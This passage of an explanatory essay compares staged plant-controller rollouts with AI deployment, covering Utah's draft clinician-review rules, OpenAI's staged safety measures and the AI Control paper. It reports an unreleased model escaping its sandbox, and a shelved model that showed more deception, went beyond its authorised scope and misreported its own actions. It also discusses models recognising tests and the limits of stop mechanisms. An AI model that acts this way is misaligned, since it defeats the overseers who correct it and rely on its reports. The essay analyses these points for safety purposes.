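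Every plant controller goes through the same change, since nobody approves an MPC's moves once its loops are closed. The operator, alarms and trips still monitor the plant every minute, but in stage three of the acne pilot, much of the continuous monitoring falls to patients, who may not recognize a wrong prescription.

In November 2026, Utah's AI office posted draft legislation on this point, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. This excludes checks of only a sample, checks made afterwards, and reviews by clinicians with too many cases or too little time. Only stage one of the acne pilot meets this definition. The draft would still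 allow the later stages, but only under a temporary contract with the state.

The draft also excludes any arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. Operators supervise closed-loop controllers this way, which plants can accept because the process usually leaves time to step in and a trip acts if the operator doesn't. Without those two protections, a busy supervisor's failure to object is weak evidence that an action was right.

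Supervisors also need to feel free to disagree with the AI. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. That share fell to 48.8% among people who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A physician who expects to be judged more harshly for overruling an AI has a reason to follow it even when it seems wrong, just as an operator who must justify every switch-off has a reason to leave the controller on. Publishing the AI's error rate appears to reduce this pressure.

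### How AI developers stage and withhold releases

Developers of general-purpose models have begun to use stages too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three: research in sandboxes (closed computing environments), use inside the company under close monitoring, and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without internet access, and monitoring automatically stops the work if a model reaches the internet anyway. The company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

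Thirty-five seconds is a short time for a plant. The faulty controller in the vessel example would move its valve by 0.3% in that time, which would eventually warm the vessel by 0.6 °C. A software agent that issues one command per second would issue 35 commands, and a thousand such agents would issue 35,000. The 35 seconds also begin only when the instruction is given, after someone or something has noticed the problem.

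OpenAI had reason to control the research stage. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

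A plant controller in prediction mode cannot move any equipment, so the early stages of its introduction are nearly harmless. A model with access to computers, however, can do damage while its developers are still training and testing it. A check at release comes too late to prevent that damage, so limits on the model have to be in place from the first training run.

Governments have also asked for staged releases. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). This resembles closing one loop at a time, but a plant that starts with a valve range of 1% makes each possible fault smaller, whereas a developer that starts with ten customers only reduces the number of places where a fault can occur, because each customer gets the full model. If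 one misuse could cause a disaster, even ten customers may be too many.

The clearest case of a developer stopping at a gate is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, confirmed on 28 September 2026, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its own actions.

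Beaumont (2026) writes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the shelved model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, an improvement OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Plant engineers face a similar trade-off, because a controller tuned to correct errors faster also makes larger moves when its model is wrong.

OpenAI was able to refuse partly because it had a fallback in the earlier model, which customers could keep using. Comparing the new model with its predecessor also made a usable exit test, though its strictness depends on how good the predecessor was. If each new model only has to match the last one, a weakness they all share will never stop a release.

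One refusal shows that the gate can stop a model, but not how many unsafe models it would let through. The company writes the tests, runs them and decides what to do with the results, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the tests are. If developers retrain a rejected model until it passes the same tests, they may select for a model that is good at those tests. This problem is worse if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Using new tests for each attempt would help, just as a plant should check a refitted model on data it did not use for fitting.

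### The dispute over safety engineering

Some researchers want AI developers to go much further and adopt system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a whole system, including its people and organisations. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that designing the model well is not enough to make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must also cover the setting in which people use it and the institutions around it. The Bayer explosion supports this view, since even a perfect control program would have helped little while crews routinely bypassed an interlock.

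A general-purpose model has no single use to analyse. To address this, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. The domain describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. Assessors can then examine a model's hazards in one defined use, even if they cannot examine the model in general.

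This may not be enough. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) warn in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in the most advanced models. Engineers doing a hazard study of a column can go through every flow, temperature and pressure because they know what the equipment does, but nobody can list the hazards of a capability that hasn't been discovered yet.

Another reason for doubt is that ordinary failure analysis assumes nothing is deliberately looking for gaps in the protection. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *AI Control*. They had a strong model write code that might contain a deliberate flaw, and tested whether a weaker but trusted model and a few human checks could catch it. Designing for an opponent is normal in computer security, but plant engineers do not do it when they estimate how often a valve will stick.

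Neither of these papers rejects safety engineering, and the two sides disagree more about broad systems than narrow ones. Khlaaf's approach works well for the acne app, because the company has already defined the patients, the treatments and the point at which a doctor takes over. For an agent with broad computer access, a written domain has little effect unless something enforces it, and the doubters are right that a hazard study cannot do that. But Dobbe's point also holds for such an agent, because who may give it a password is an organisational question.

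The Utah draft puts part of this work on the user. For each AI tool, a hospital would have to record which version is in use, which patients the tool serves, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, and who must be told about failures. This makes sense because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every hospital's procedures. The hospital still needs the developer to tell it how the model was trained, since it cannot see that itself.

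### The cost of waiting

The most practical objection to this review is that it delays benefits. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* acknowledges that many patients face physical or financial barriers to seeing a physician for a renewal. Doctronic defends itself by citing average waits of about 26 days for new patients in large American cities (Medical Economics, 2026), and says that people who can't get timely refills go without their medicine. Safety reviews tend to miss this harm because no one files an incident report when a patient waits.

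One reply is that staging delays a system's independence more than it delays its use. Patients in the first stage of the acne pilot receive treatment, with a physician's approval. Staged rollouts can also be quick when an organisation does them often, as Statoil's were. A serious early accident could shut down a programme for much longer than a review would have taken.

This reply is weaker for everyone outside the first 100 patients, and weaker still for someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets. Suppose that going without a drug for a month seriously harms one patient in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that automatic renewal is less dangerous than that, Doctronic would need about 3,000 renewals without serious harm, which is 12 times the 250 in each class. The pilot is therefore too small to show whether automatic renewal is safer or more dangerous than waiting.

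If a regulator demanded 3,000 clean cases before allowing any AI renewals, those patients would go without help in the meantime. The regulator could instead let the AI prepare renewals immediately and have physicians approve them in batches small enough that they can read each one, so patients get medicine while the evidence builds up. The number of physicians would then limit how many renewals can be approved, so it makes sense to drop advance approval for the simplest renewals first and keep the physicians' time for drugs where a mistake would be hard to reverse.
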